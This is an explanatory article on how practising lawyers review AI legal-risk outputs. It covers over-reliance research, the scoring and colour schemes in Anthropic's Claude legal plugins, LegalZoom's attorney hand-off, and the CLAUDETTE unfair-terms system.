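# How practising lawyers review AI assessments of legal risk

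## What an AI legal risk output contains and what a lawyer reviews

Lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to read contracts, claims and court filings and to point out legal exposure. Most current tools run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These tools return a legal risk output, which contains a finding about the document, a risk class such as "high" or "low", and a reason. Better tools also show the source passage, which is the exact text that the finding is based on, and some attach a confidence score. The reviewing lawyer then accepts, changes or rejects the output and is responsible for the result.

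In a hypothetical example, a company is about to buy payroll software. The contract's liability clause limits what the supplier must pay if something goes wrong. An AI tool has compared the clause with the company's playbook, its written positions on which contract terms it prefers, accepts and refuses, and has marked the clause "high risk". The company's lawyer has ten minutes to decide whether to agree with the rating. Each part of the tool's output can fail in a different way.

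| Part | What the tool returned | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The supplier's liability stops at one year's fees | A later amendment raised the limit |
| Risk class | High | The contract is so small that the company would sign anyway |
| Reason | The playbook asks for at least two years' fees | That minimum applies only to larger contracts; the real trouble is that the limit also covers leaked employee data |
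| Source passage | Clause 14.2, quoted in full | The quotation is accurate, but clause 22 overrides clause 14.2 |
| Confidence | 9 out of 10 | The number has little to do with how often the tool is right |

A lawyer checks the finding mostly by reading the contract, and two lawyers with the whole contract open would seldom disagree about it. The risk class also depends on the size of the deal and how much loss the company can bear. In *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) separate legal tasks, such as document review, from legal judgments, such as assessing liability. They count spotting contract provisions that need specialised review as a judgment, and they regard errors in such complex labels as the riskiest because these errors are consequential and hard to detect.

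When an AI assigns the right risk class for the wrong reason, a lawyer can easily accept the reason without checking it. The payroll lawyer agrees that the clause is high risk and negotiates a higher limit of two years' fees, but leaves the leaked-data problem in the contract. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier research on how agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

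Confidence scores deserve the least weight of the five parts. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) covered 11 models and found that their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, and by the most on hard tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the one whose stated confidence best matched how often it was right.

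The closest legal evidence comes from *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), which tested three consumer chatbots on 60 scenarios from Indian contract law. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, the supporting authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI was wrong while giving a confidence score of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Accuracy was 80% to 100% on the basics of contract formation, but only 50% to 70% on the ten scenarios about remedies that a 2018 statute had changed. The prompt told the chatbots to rule like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which the researchers acknowledge may have raised the confidence scores. A commercial tool with different instructions could do better, but a buyer would need to see test results that show it.

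### False findings and missed risks

Errors in the table's first four rows appear in the output, where a lawyer can test them. A false finding, such as an invented case or a misread clause, is one of these errors, and the research literature calls it an error of commission. A missed risk, which the output does not mention, is an error of omission. Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, that a lawyer can check an error of commission against the record but can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in the output points to it.

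Some false findings are harder to catch than others. Invented citations are the easiest, because a cited rule either exists or doesn't, as David Howorth of the contract software company Avvoka put it (Law Gazette, 2026). Misdescriptions are harder. Williams describes a 2026 test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of AI systems that check citations in legal briefs. The systems reliably found cases that did not exist, but not cases that the brief had misrepresented. The most sensitive system found 83% of the planted errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, so a lawyer would still have had to read most of what it flagged. Similarly, a lawyer can find a misquoted contract clause in seconds with a text search, but recognising that a clause has been misread takes legal thought.

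Suppose that a schedule at the back of the payroll contract obliges the company to cover any third party's claim against the supplier, without limit, and that the tool returned nothing about it. The lawyer can confirm every word of the output on clause 14.2 and still accept the larger exposure. Ten minutes is enough to read one clause, compare it with the playbook and search for amendments, but not to read the whole contract.

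Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch omissions "even in principle". That is right about the output alone, but a lawyer who knows what payroll contracts usually contain can list the clauses she expects and look for each one, which takes less work than starting over. The list would lead her to the indemnity in the schedule, which is an ordinary one, but would probably not help her find a term that nobody thought to list.

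### Reviewable outputs and appropriate reliance

An output is reviewable if a lawyer can check its correctness with less effort than redoing the work. The definition is based on effort because the benefit of an explanation seems to depend on it too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and others in which explanations helped, where checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone. A lawyer can check "Clause 14.2 sets one year's fees; the playbook requires two" in a minute, but checking "This clause favours the supplier by market standards" could take an afternoon. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) warns that checking can take more effort than doing the job by hand. The same output can be reviewable for false findings but not for missed risks.

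Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output that the person would have judged correctly alone. Some researchers count every acceptance of wrong advice, but the narrower definition isolates the harm that the tool adds, and *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) singles out the cases it covers as the most damaging. They stem from automation bias, which Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Gultekin-Várkonyi, describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. Automation bias leads people both to follow incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the tool did not flag.

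Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared people who answered questions alone with people who had a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. The study included three experiments and more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). People got about 46% right working alone, 71% with correct advice and about 31% with faulty advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Faulty advice still lowered accuracy when the researchers added time pressure, and when they paid for right answers and gave feedback. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors.

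Those participants were not lawyers. By contrast, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judges' decisions, finds that risk-assessment tools have had at most a very modest effect. The good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States. A contract lawyer with ten minutes to review an AI's fluent written reason has legal training, as judges do, but works in conditions like those of the experiment's participants, and it is hard to say which matters more.

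The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Williams measures it by two rates: how often a reviewer accepts correct output, and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output. A single accuracy figure can hide differences in these rates, as an invented example shows. A tool assigns risk classes to 100 clauses and gets 90 right. One lawyer approves everything, accepting all 90 correct classes and catching none of the ten errors. Another accepts 81 of the correct classes, wrongly changes the other nine, and corrects nine of the ten errors. Both finish with 90 correct classes, but some of the second lawyer's mistakes may cause needless arguments over harmless clauses, while some of the first lawyer's may leave a dangerous term in a signed contract.

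Even the two rates don't show whether a lawyer who agreed with a correct output had checked it or already held the same view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, ten of which used a stricter method. Participants decide first, then see the advice and may change their answer. Researchers count how often participants who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often those who were right at first rejected wrong advice. Because 20 of the 22 experiments tested lay people, a law firm might want to run the same exercise with its own lawyers on old contracts. Deciding before seeing the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. However, this extra step takes up much of the time that the tool was meant to save.

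### Professional duties and three kinds of human involvement

A lawyer has the same duties of competence, supervision and independent judgment whether a person or an AI tool produced the draft. Competence means having the knowledge and skill that the matter requires, and the New York State Bar Association's comment on the state's competence rule extends this to keeping up with the benefits and risks of the technology a lawyer uses. Supervision means taking reasonable steps to see that a junior, a paralegal or an outside provider does delegated work properly. Independent judgment means that the advice must be the lawyer's own. An advisory committee of the New York courts similarly allows judges to delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. So the payroll lawyer needs to understand liability clauses and the tool's weaknesses, treat the output as she would a junior's note, and decide for herself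 whether the risk is high. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024, how much checking this takes depends on the tool and the task. Williams objects that nobody has measured the error rates a lawyer would need to decide how much is enough.

A human reviewer can approve each output, check a sample, or step in only when an output is escalated. Most people picture the reviewer approving each output, which suits a court filing or a single important contract. But this depends on the reviewer staying alert through a long run of correct outputs, when automation bias tends to set in.

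Sampling has a good record in technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a large set of documents to find those relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted this kind of review for over a decade. Lawyers label a sample and estimate recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the software found. Williams gives three reasons why this works: the set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. A company that runs a tool over 4,000 existing supplier contracts is in much the same position, provided that it also samples the contracts the tool marked "low". But the payroll lawyer has only one contract, and she cannot tell from a good average elsewhere whether this output is correct.

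Under escalation, a finding goes to a more senior or specialised lawyer only when a stated rule requires it, for instance when the risk class is "high". This saves the most time but relies most heavily on the tool, because no lawyer sees a risk that it misses or wrongly rates "low". Confidence scores are a poor trigger for escalation. If a firm had used the chatbots that John and colleagues tested and escalated only verdicts with a score below 9, no lawyer would have seen the high-confidence errors, including about 19 in Meta AI's 60 answers.

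### How many lawyers use AI

In most surveys published in 2026, a majority of lawyers use AI, but the size of that majority varies. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on more than 700 respondents. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys reported using it at least weekly, and contract review was among the uses with double-digit growth.

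The highest figure for AI use, 94% of 543 UK legal professionals, comes from *Scaling up* by LexisNexis, which sells legal AI. The National Association for Law Placement and its foundation surveyed lawyers who had graduated in 2022 and found some of the lowest figures, 54% in Canada and 48% in the United States (Mach, 2026, *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*). Another 30% of the Canadians had AI tools but rarely used them, and would have counted as users under a looser question. For regular use, an estimate of 50% to 70% seems safer than the headline numbers.

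The share of LexisNexis's respondents who worry about inaccurate output rose from 57% in early 2024 to 83% in mid-2026, and 52% worry about becoming too reliant on AI. The software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025, and nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work, according to LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). In the same survey, 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9% said their firm enforced a written policy, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026). Many lawyers who review AI output must therefore decide for themselves what a review involves.

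Risk flagging is already among the most automated legal functions, according to a survey by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal, reported by Legal Cheek. But 45% of respondents called final approval of a contract off limits for AI.

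## Colour-coded risk ratings: Anthropic's legal plugins

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, publishes the rules its legal tools use to assign a risk class, so a lawyer can trace a colour-coded rating back to the steps that should have produced it. The rules are in skills, plain-text instructions that Claude reads before it starts a task. A plugin bundles several skills for one kind of work. Anthropic released its first legal plugin in early 2026 and a larger suite, Claude for Legal, that May. The published rules are not evidence that the ratings are right, and a language model can depart from its instructions.

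The first plugin contains two rating schemes. One multiplies a risk's severity by its likelihood, and the other flags contract clauses that depart from the company's playbook. Both use green, yellow and red, but the colours mean different things in each scheme.

### How the risk score works

Anthropic's *Legal Risk Assessment Skill* has Claude rate the severity and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5. Most severity levels correspond to a share of the value of the contract or deal.

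| Level | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible: no material effect | Remote: no known precedent in similar situations |
| 2 | Low: a loss under 1% of the deal's value | Unlikely: little precedent, and specific events would have to trigger it |
| 3 | Moderate: 1% to 5%, with noticeable disruption | Possible: some precedent and foreseeable triggers |
| 4 | High: 5% to 25%, with likely publicity | Likely: clear precedent and common triggers |
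| 5 | Critical: over 25%, with regulatory action likely | Almost certain: the triggers are present or imminent |

The severity levels combine money, disruption, publicity and regulatory attention, with no rule for choosing a level when these factors point to different ones. The likelihood levels have no percentages. Claude multiplies the severity and likelihood ratings, and the score falls into one of four bands.

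| Score | Class | Who hears about the risk | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Green (low) | Nobody beyond the team member responsible | Accepts and records it, with a review every quarter or year |
| 5–9 | Yellow (medium) | A named owner and the business staff concerned | Negotiates or adds controls, with a review about once a month |
| 10–15 | Orange (high) | The head of legal or another senior lawyer, and business leaders | Writes a full memo and a contingency plan, and considers outside counsel |
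| 16–25 | Red (critical) | The general counsel, top executives or the board | Hires specialist outside counsel at once and reviews the risk at least daily |

Of the 25 possible combinations, eight are green, seven yellow, six orange and four red. A risk is red only if both ratings are 4 or 5. For example, a loss of more than a quarter of the contract's value scores 15, which is orange, if its likelihood is rated "possible".

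A separate list covers matters that go to outside counsel whatever their score, including any lawsuit, government investigation or possible criminal liability. A small lawsuit that the company will probably win could score 4, which requires no escalation, but still need outside counsel under the list. Where the two conflict, the list seems safer to follow, because anyone can check whether a lawsuit exists, while the score depends on two estimates.

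Anthropic describes the whole framework as a starting point that each organisation should adapt to its own risk appetite. The problems below are therefore in the default settings, although changing the band limits alone would not fix most of them.

### Two risks on a $2 million contract

Suppose a company is about to sign a $2 million contract with two risks. Risk A is a serious failure by the supplier, and Risk B is a series of small extra charges. The percentages are assumptions, as is the likelihood level chosen for each.

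| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | $400,000 | $30,000 |
| Share of the contract's value | 20% | 1.5% |
| Severity | 4 (high) | 3 (moderate) |
| Assumed chance | 20% | 70% |
| Likelihood | 2 (unlikely) | 4 (likely) |
| Score | 8 | 12 |
| Class | Yellow | Orange |
| Expected loss | $80,000 | $21,000 |

The expected loss is the possible loss multiplied by its chance, or roughly what the risk would cost on average if the company signed many such contracts. Risk A's expected loss is almost four times Risk B's, yet Risk B gets the higher class. The head of legal is told about the extra charges, while a named owner checks monthly on the supplier's possible failure.

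The reversal comes mainly from the severity scale. Each boundary is five times the one before (1%, 5%, 25%), but the severity number rises by only one. Risk A's loss is 13 times as large as Risk B's, but its severity number is only a third higher. The likelihood numbers distort less, because Risk B is 3.5 times as probable as Risk A and its likelihood number is twice as high.

Multiplying severity by likelihood also hides how much each contributed to the score. A remote risk with critical severity (5 × 1) and an almost certain nuisance (1 × 5) both score 5, so both are yellow and have the same recommended actions. On the same contract, the critical risk might be a 2% chance of losing $1.5 million (an expected loss of $30,000), and the nuisance a 95% chance of losing $1,000 (an expected loss of $950).

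There are sensible ways to rank risks other than by expected loss. A manager could, for example, deal with Risk B first because it will probably happen soon and is easy to fix. But most companies would fear a single $400,000 loss more than its expected loss suggests, which makes the yellow rating harder to defend.

### Criticism of risk matrices and the reply

Risk matrices, the tables that turn frequency and severity ratings into a priority, drew criticism long before language models filled them in. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and found that they can rate the smaller risk higher, as happens with Risks A and B. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a fault known as range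 compression. In Anthropic's scheme, a $600,000 loss on the $2 million contract gets the same severity rating as a $20 million loss, because the top level has no upper limit.

According to Cox, matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. They can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than random choice. Contract risks plausibly fit this pattern, since invoice disputes are common and ruinous data leaks are rare. Cox shows only that this failure is possible, not that a legal team would do better by choosing at random. Finding out how often it happens would require testing a matrix on a real set of contract risks.

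The later *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing the matrices with fully quantitative assessment. One of these problems affects every score in Anthropic's scheme. The levels are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two levels has no clear meaning. An article in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, covers matrices in oil and gas, where they appear in major standards. It concludes that some of their flaws can be corrected and that others are more problematic.

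One way to correct the scores is to raise Anthropic's severity numbers fivefold at each level (1, 5, 25, 125, 625). Risk A would then score 250 and Risk B 100, which is the right order. In online experiments with 2,699 participants, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found that people understood a matrix with uneven steps better when its labels rose unevenly too. It also found that a matrix isn't always better than plain text.

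Full quantification is harder to justify because it needs a probability for each legal risk, and lawyers seldom have the data to estimate one. The 20% for Risk A is a guess. Still, a colleague can dispute "20%" more precisely than "unlikely".

The colours can also distort decisions. The Winton Centre, a risk communication group at the University of Cambridge, found that people prefer changes that move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. Suppose the company can win only one concession from the supplier. Cutting the chance of Risk B from 70% to 50%, or "possible", would lower its score to 9 and turn it yellow, saving $6,000 in expected loss. Halving the possible loss from Risk A would save $40,000 but leave its score at 8, because $200,000 is still between 5% and 25% of the contract's value. A lawyer who chose by colour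 would therefore ask for the concession that saves less.

The Winton Centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. In a 2023 paper quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, Proto and colleagues allow that colour may suit a matrix that shows when people must act, as Anthropic's bands do. But according to the same passage, colour is more doubtful where a matrix lacks clear numerical cut-offs, and Anthropic's likelihood scale has none.

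The main defence of matrices is that they are for sorting work, not measuring loss. Talbot (2018) accepts that they have many limitations, but values them for prompting discussion, bringing some consistency to priorities, and directing attention to the biggest risks. The discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also finds the critics mostly right within the scope of their studies, but objects that judging a poorly defined matrix apart from the inputs people give it doesn't reflect real use.

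*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that many people believe a risk matrix's colours follow an underlying numerical ranking, and that Cox worked out when they do. A modest test of Anthropic's grid is whether every red risk has a larger expected loss than every green one. Suppose that "remote" means at most a 10% chance and "likely" at least 60%. On the $2 million contract, the largest expected loss in the green band is then $50,000 and the smallest in the red band is $60,000, so the grid passes, but narrowly and only with these cut-offs. Yellow is much less reliable, because a remote chance of a critical loss is yellow however large the loss is. A 10% chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $200,000, more than three times the smallest in the red band.

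The sorting defence therefore works only for risks at the extremes, not for those in the middle, where the scheme determines whether a senior lawyer hears about a risk. It also depends on people discussing the ratings. When Claude fills in both numbers and the lawyer receives a finished memo, the discussion Talbot values happens only if the lawyer starts it.

### Playbook flags

Anthropic's *Contract Review Skill* contains the other scheme. Claude first identifies the type of contract and which side the user is on. It then reads the whole contract, because one clause can offset another, and compares each important clause with the playbook.

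| Colour | What the playbook flag means | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The clause matches the company's standard position, improves on it, or differs only slightly | The supplier's liability stops at 18 months' fees, and the standard is 12 | No negotiation |
| Yellow | The clause misses the standard but is negotiable | The limit is six months' fees | Claude drafts new wording and a fallback |
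| Red | The clause is outside the acceptable range, meets a stated escalation rule or poses a material risk | The contract has no limit on liability | A senior lawyer, outside counsel or a business decision-maker must look at it |

A flag depends mostly on how far the clause is from the company's own position, while the risk score depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, so the same clause can get very different colours. A contract that leaves the company's own liability unlimited gets a red flag, but if a claim against the company is a remote possibility, the risk scores at most 5, which is yellow. Anthropic's examples also differ. In the risk assessment rules, an unlimited indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) in a material area is an example of orange. In the contract review rules, a broad, one-sided, unlimited indemnity is an example of red.

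The opposite combination, a green flag and a red risk score, is more dangerous. Suppose the playbook accepts a liability limit of 12 months' fees, and the supplier has leaked customer data twice in the past year. The clause gets a green flag because it matches the playbook, but another leak could have a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 4, which scores 16 and is red. If the company looked only at flags, nobody would negotiate the clause.

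Red flags and red scores also go to different people. A red flag goes to a senior lawyer or someone with authority to approve the deal, which is closer to the treatment of an orange risk. A red score can go to the board and requires outside counsel immediately. A manager who sees only "red" on a dashboard can't tell whether the company has a badly worded contract or an emergency.

The limit in the payroll contract is half the playbook's figure, as in Anthropic's yellow example, so this scheme would probably flag the clause yellow rather than "high". If the company had no playbook, Claude would compare the clause with general commercial standards and label the review accordingly. The label is useful, but the lawyer would then have no written position to check the flag against.

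### What a lawyer needs in order to challenge a class

If a tool returns only "yellow" for Risk A, a lawyer can disagree but can't locate the mistake. If it also gives the severity and likelihood scores, she can see that the yellow rating depends on the word "unlikely". If she thinks "possible" is more accurate, the score rises from 8 to 12 and the risk becomes orange. She also needs the band limits to see which disagreements would change the colour. Raising the severity of Risk A from 4 to 5 would also make it orange, but lowering it to 3 would leave it yellow.

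The assumed facts can matter more than either judgment. Anthropic's likelihood scale doesn't specify a time period, so the 20% chance of Risk A could apply to one year or to the whole contract. A lawyer who doesn't know which period the rating is based on can't tell whether the risk is yellow or red. If the chance is 20% in each year of a five-year contract, and the years are independent, it is about 67% over the term. The risk is then "likely", scores 16 and turns red.

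The deal's value needs the same scrutiny, because the severity score depends on it. A $30,000 loss has a severity of 2 on a $10 million contract, 3 on a $2 million contract and 5 on a $100,000 contract. Scoring losses this way makes sense when deciding whether to sign a single deal. But a company that ranks all its contracts by score would place some small losses on small contracts above much larger losses on big ones.

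To check a playbook flag, the lawyer needs to see the exact playbook position, and any condition on it, next to the exact clause. In the payroll example, the quoted two-year minimum would look right, and the lawyer would catch the error only by seeing that the minimum is limited to larger contracts.

Anthropic's memo template for the risk score meets several of these needs. It has separate entries for severity and likelihood, each with a rationale, followed by the score and colour. The severity rationale includes the possible financial loss, and later entries list the factors that raise or lower the risk and the risk that would remain after the proposed measures. The template has no entries for a probability, a time period or the band limits. A legal team could add these in a few lines, since the template is an editable text file.

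### What the Claude for Legal suite changed

Anthropic announced the suite of 12 plugins for different kinds of legal work on 12 May 2026, in *Claude per il settore legale*. Each plugin starts with an interview about the team's playbook, escalation chain and approach to risk. The documentation for the contracts plugin, *Commercial Counsel Plugin*, also asks for five to ten recently signed agreements, to show Claude which positions the team has taken in practice.

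The suite's skill for supplier contracts, *Vendor Agreement Review*, assigns each term one of four levels of legal risk by rule, not by multiplying scores. A term is critical if it is on the team's "never accept" list or is a deal-breaker, and high if it is outside the range of acceptable fallbacks. It is medium if it is within that range but short of the standard position, and low if the playbook tolerates it or it differs only in style. If a term fits none of these levels, Claude should ask the user how to rate it and offer to record the answer.

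Each finding quotes the playbook and the contract together, then gives an explanation, proposed wording and a fallback. A lawyer can check most classes by comparing two short passages, which is far easier than checking a product of two estimates. The skill rates business friction separately, so she can agree that a term would slow down deals without agreeing that it is legally risky. However, the class no longer reflects the size or chance of a loss, so Risks A and B would both be medium if they came from terms within the fallback range.

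This scheme relies heavily on a good playbook, and the playbook can get worse over time. A scheduled program proposes an update when the team has overridden a position at least five times in 12 months. The team reviews each proposal, but if the team keeps conceding a bad term under deadline pressure, it may approve a playbook that gives the term a lower risk rating. The signed agreements from the setup interview carry a similar risk because they include past concessions.

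Several instructions address facts that a tool might otherwise assume. If the contract doesn't state its value, Claude should ask for the figure before deciding who must approve the deal, or send the deal to the more senior approver. If the contract refers to data protection terms on a website, Claude should report that it hasn't read them, not that they are missing. The instructions are less clear about deal-breakers. One tells Claude to stop the detailed review when it finds a deal-breaker, but the template for the warning says that a detailed review follows. If Claude does stop, a lawyer could take the short memo to mean that the contract has only one problem.

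The instructions on liability limits would help the payroll lawyer most. They describe the amount as the least important part of the limit, and tell Claude to state which kinds of damages the limit covers, quote the wording that defines the amount, and list which claims fall inside and outside the limit. A memo that followed them would show that leaked employee data falls under the one-year limit, which the original output left out.

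The suite also labels each legal citation by source. Citations from a research database carry the database's name, while those from a web search or the model's training carry a "verify" tag. If the team hasn't connected a research tool, every citation gets the tag. Lawyers can use the tags to decide which citations to check first, because tagged ones are more likely to be made up. The labels don't show whether a real case supports the point it is cited for.

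Anthropic describes every output as a draft for attorney review and makes the attorney responsible for the legal positions in it. The design doesn't fully match this description. The suite sorts non-disclosure agreements into green, yellow and red so that lawyers read only the ones that need it. *Commercial Counsel Plugin* says that people outside the legal team can use this feature and that green means "route to signature". Someone could therefore sign an agreement wrongly rated green before any lawyer has read it.

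Other steps require the user to answer a question first. Before a non-lawyer sends proposed changes to a supplier or routes a contract for signature, *Vendor Agreement Review* has Claude ask whether an attorney has reviewed the document, and a "yes" is enough to proceed. The question will stop someone who didn't know that the step had legal consequences, but someone in a hurry can say "yes" without getting a review.

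Anthropic's own legal team uses risk labels more cautiously, according to the company's adoption guide, *Claude for the legal industry* (2026). Marketing staff give Claude a draft, and Claude labels possible legal problems as low, medium or high risk. Lawyers still read every blog post, including those where Claude has wrongly labelled a problem as low risk. Anthropic reports that turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours.

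The guide recommends that legal teams judge a trial of Claude by the time saved and by how often lawyers keep its drafts without a meaningful rewrite. Neither measure detects over-reliance, because a lawyer who approved every draft unread would save the most time and keep the most drafts. A team using these measures would also need to count errors in the drafts its lawyers accepted.

A more recent page, Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams*, describes a playbook check that labels each clause standard, fallback, deviation or missing, next to the quoted wording. These labels are easier to verify than "high risk", and "missing" can reveal an omission if the playbook lists the clause. The page also includes praise from customers and reports that the model Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90.9% on BigLaw Bench, a test by the legal AI company Harvey. That score measures the model's legal work in general,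 not how often a clause gets the right label.

### LegalZoom's confidence scores and attorney hand-off

LegalZoom, an online legal services company, offers a Claude plugin for people who may not have a lawyer. According to Anthropic's *LegalZoom* page, the plugin identifies the type of contract and the governing law, checks terms such as liability and payment, and assigns a red, yellow or green rating. Unlike the rules of Anthropic's own plugins, it adds confidence scores to the analysis, along with disclaimers that the analysis isn't legal advice.

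A confidence score could help users decide which findings to check first, but only if it tracks accuracy and they know what it refers to. High confidence that a clause limits liability to one year's fees is different from high confidence that the limit is a serious risk. A business owner who sees "green" and a high score might also take them as permission to sign.

The plugin can connect users who have a suitable subscription with an attorney from LegalZoom's network. LegalZoom (2026) says that its connection to Claude sends the attorney the document, Claude's analysis, the risk flags and the conversation before the call. This saves the client from explaining everything again and gives the attorney the full contract to check. However, an attorney who reads the flags first may stop looking for other problems, so it seems better to read the contract before the analysis.

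LegalZoom says the attorney's tasks include spotting risks that AI tools aren't equipped to catch, but it describes the hand-off as starting when Claude identifies a high-risk clause or a complex compliance issue. A user with an all-green result has little reason to book the call, even though the attorney might have found a risk that Claude missed. Anthropic wrote its risk assessment rules for in-house legal teams, but here a layperson relying on the colours decides whether to escalate.

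## Reasons for a risk class: unfair contract terms and illegal-content reports

A lawyer can test the colour bands in Anthropic's plugins against a score or a playbook position, but many legal classes have neither. Whether a consumer contract term is unfair, for example, depends on a legal standard that courts apply case by case, so the lawyer has to test the reason given for the class. How much she can test depends on the form of that reason.

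### CLAUDETTE and its three grades

CLAUDETTE is a research system that finds potentially unfair clauses in the terms of service of online platforms. Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018), in *CLAUDETTE*, describe how they built it around the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. Under Article 3, a term is unfair if the consumer had no chance to negotiate it and if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. (The payroll contract is between two businesses, so the directive wouldn't cover it.)

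The team collected the terms of 50 platforms, including Facebook, Spotify and Uber, and graded clauses in eight categories as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. A clause that lets consumers sue where they live is clearly fair, and one that sends them to a court in another country is clearly unfair, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on this. A clause is potentially unfair if a lawyer could make a good argument against it but has no decisive ruling to cite, or if its fairness depends on the circumstances.

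The middle grade partly measures how settled the law is, so it is easy to misread as "mildly unfair". The team gave it to every clause that lets a provider change the terms, because the Court of Justice hadn't yet ruled on such clauses. A right to change the terms at any time without notice therefore got the same grade as a much milder clause.

CLAUDETTE highlighted the sentences it classed as potentially unfair in a contract the user pasted in. It named a category for each, such as "unilateral change", but didn't return the three grades. The version on the public website had a recall of about 78%, and about 81% of its flags were correct. The researchers wanted to spare senior lawyers from searching whole contracts, and left the legal assessment to them. A category is enough for that purpose, but it doesn't include a reason that the lawyer could agree or disagree with.

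In *Memory networks for consumer protection*, Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) doubled the collection to 100 contracts, kept the five hardest categories, and added a list of legal rationales for each. The unilateral change category has seven, including that the provider can make changes for any reason, that it gives no notice, and that consumers must check the website for updates themselves. The software compares a clause with every rationale in the category, scores each match, and uses the clause and the matching rationales to decide whether the clause is unfair. The lawyer can then see which rationales matched.

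When the best version gave rationales for unilateral-change clauses, its top one was among those chosen by the experts in 85% of cases. A program that always gives the most common rationale would have been right in 84%. For termination clauses, which have 28 possible rationales, both figures were 39%. For arbitration clauses, the best version scored 74%, compared with 70% for that program. A claim that a tool gives "85% accurate reasons" is therefore hard to judge without knowing what a fixed answer would score.

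These systems are now mainly of historical interest. A language model can write a reason for any clause in any category without a list of rationales. It also makes different mistakes. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) gave CLAUDETTE's sentences to five OpenAI models, all since superseded, with a short description of what makes a term unfair. The models found 89% to 92% of the unfair sentences, but only 29% to 43% of their flags were correct. If 110 of 1,000 sentences were unfair, the most precise of the five would find about 100 of them and wrongly flag about 135 others. The 2018 system would find about 86 and wrongly flag about 21. The comparison is rough because the two studies divided the data differently.

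The prompt required the models to return labels without explanations. A lawyer with 235 unexplained flags would have to work out for herself why each clause might be unfair, including the 135 that aren't unfair. With a good reason for each flag, she could quickly dismiss most of those 135.

### Four forms of reason for one clause

Suppose a lawyer at a consumer organisation is reviewing the terms of a photo storage service, and her AI tool has classed this clause as potentially unfair: "We may change these terms at any time without notice." The tool could give its reason in any of four forms.

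| Form of reason | What the tool might return | What the lawyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "change", "at any time", "without notice" | Whether the words are in the clause |
| Contrast with a fair clause | A fair clause would give 30 days' notice and let users cancel first | Whether the contract gives notice or a right to cancel anywhere else, and whether the other clause really is fair |
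| Legal rule applied to the text | Under Article 3, users couldn't negotiate the clause, and it binds them to changes they haven't seen | Whether the rule is stated correctly, and whether the facts meet each condition |
| Arguments for and against | For: users could face new charges before they hear of them. Against: the service is free and users can leave whenever they like | Whether each argument is true, what is missing, and which side is stronger |

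Highlighted words are the weakest form of reason. Like a source passage, they help the lawyer find the relevant text but leave the legal reasoning to her. "You may cancel at any time without notice" contains most of the same words as an unfair cancellation term, but it favours the consumer. In *Contrast Is All You Need*, Kilic, Bex and Gatt (2023) extracted the words that pushed two models towards particular types of contract provision. Some were informative, such as "dividend" for provisions on share adjustments, but others were stop words, common words that carry little meaning. The researchers did not have legal experts judge the highlights, leaving that to future work.

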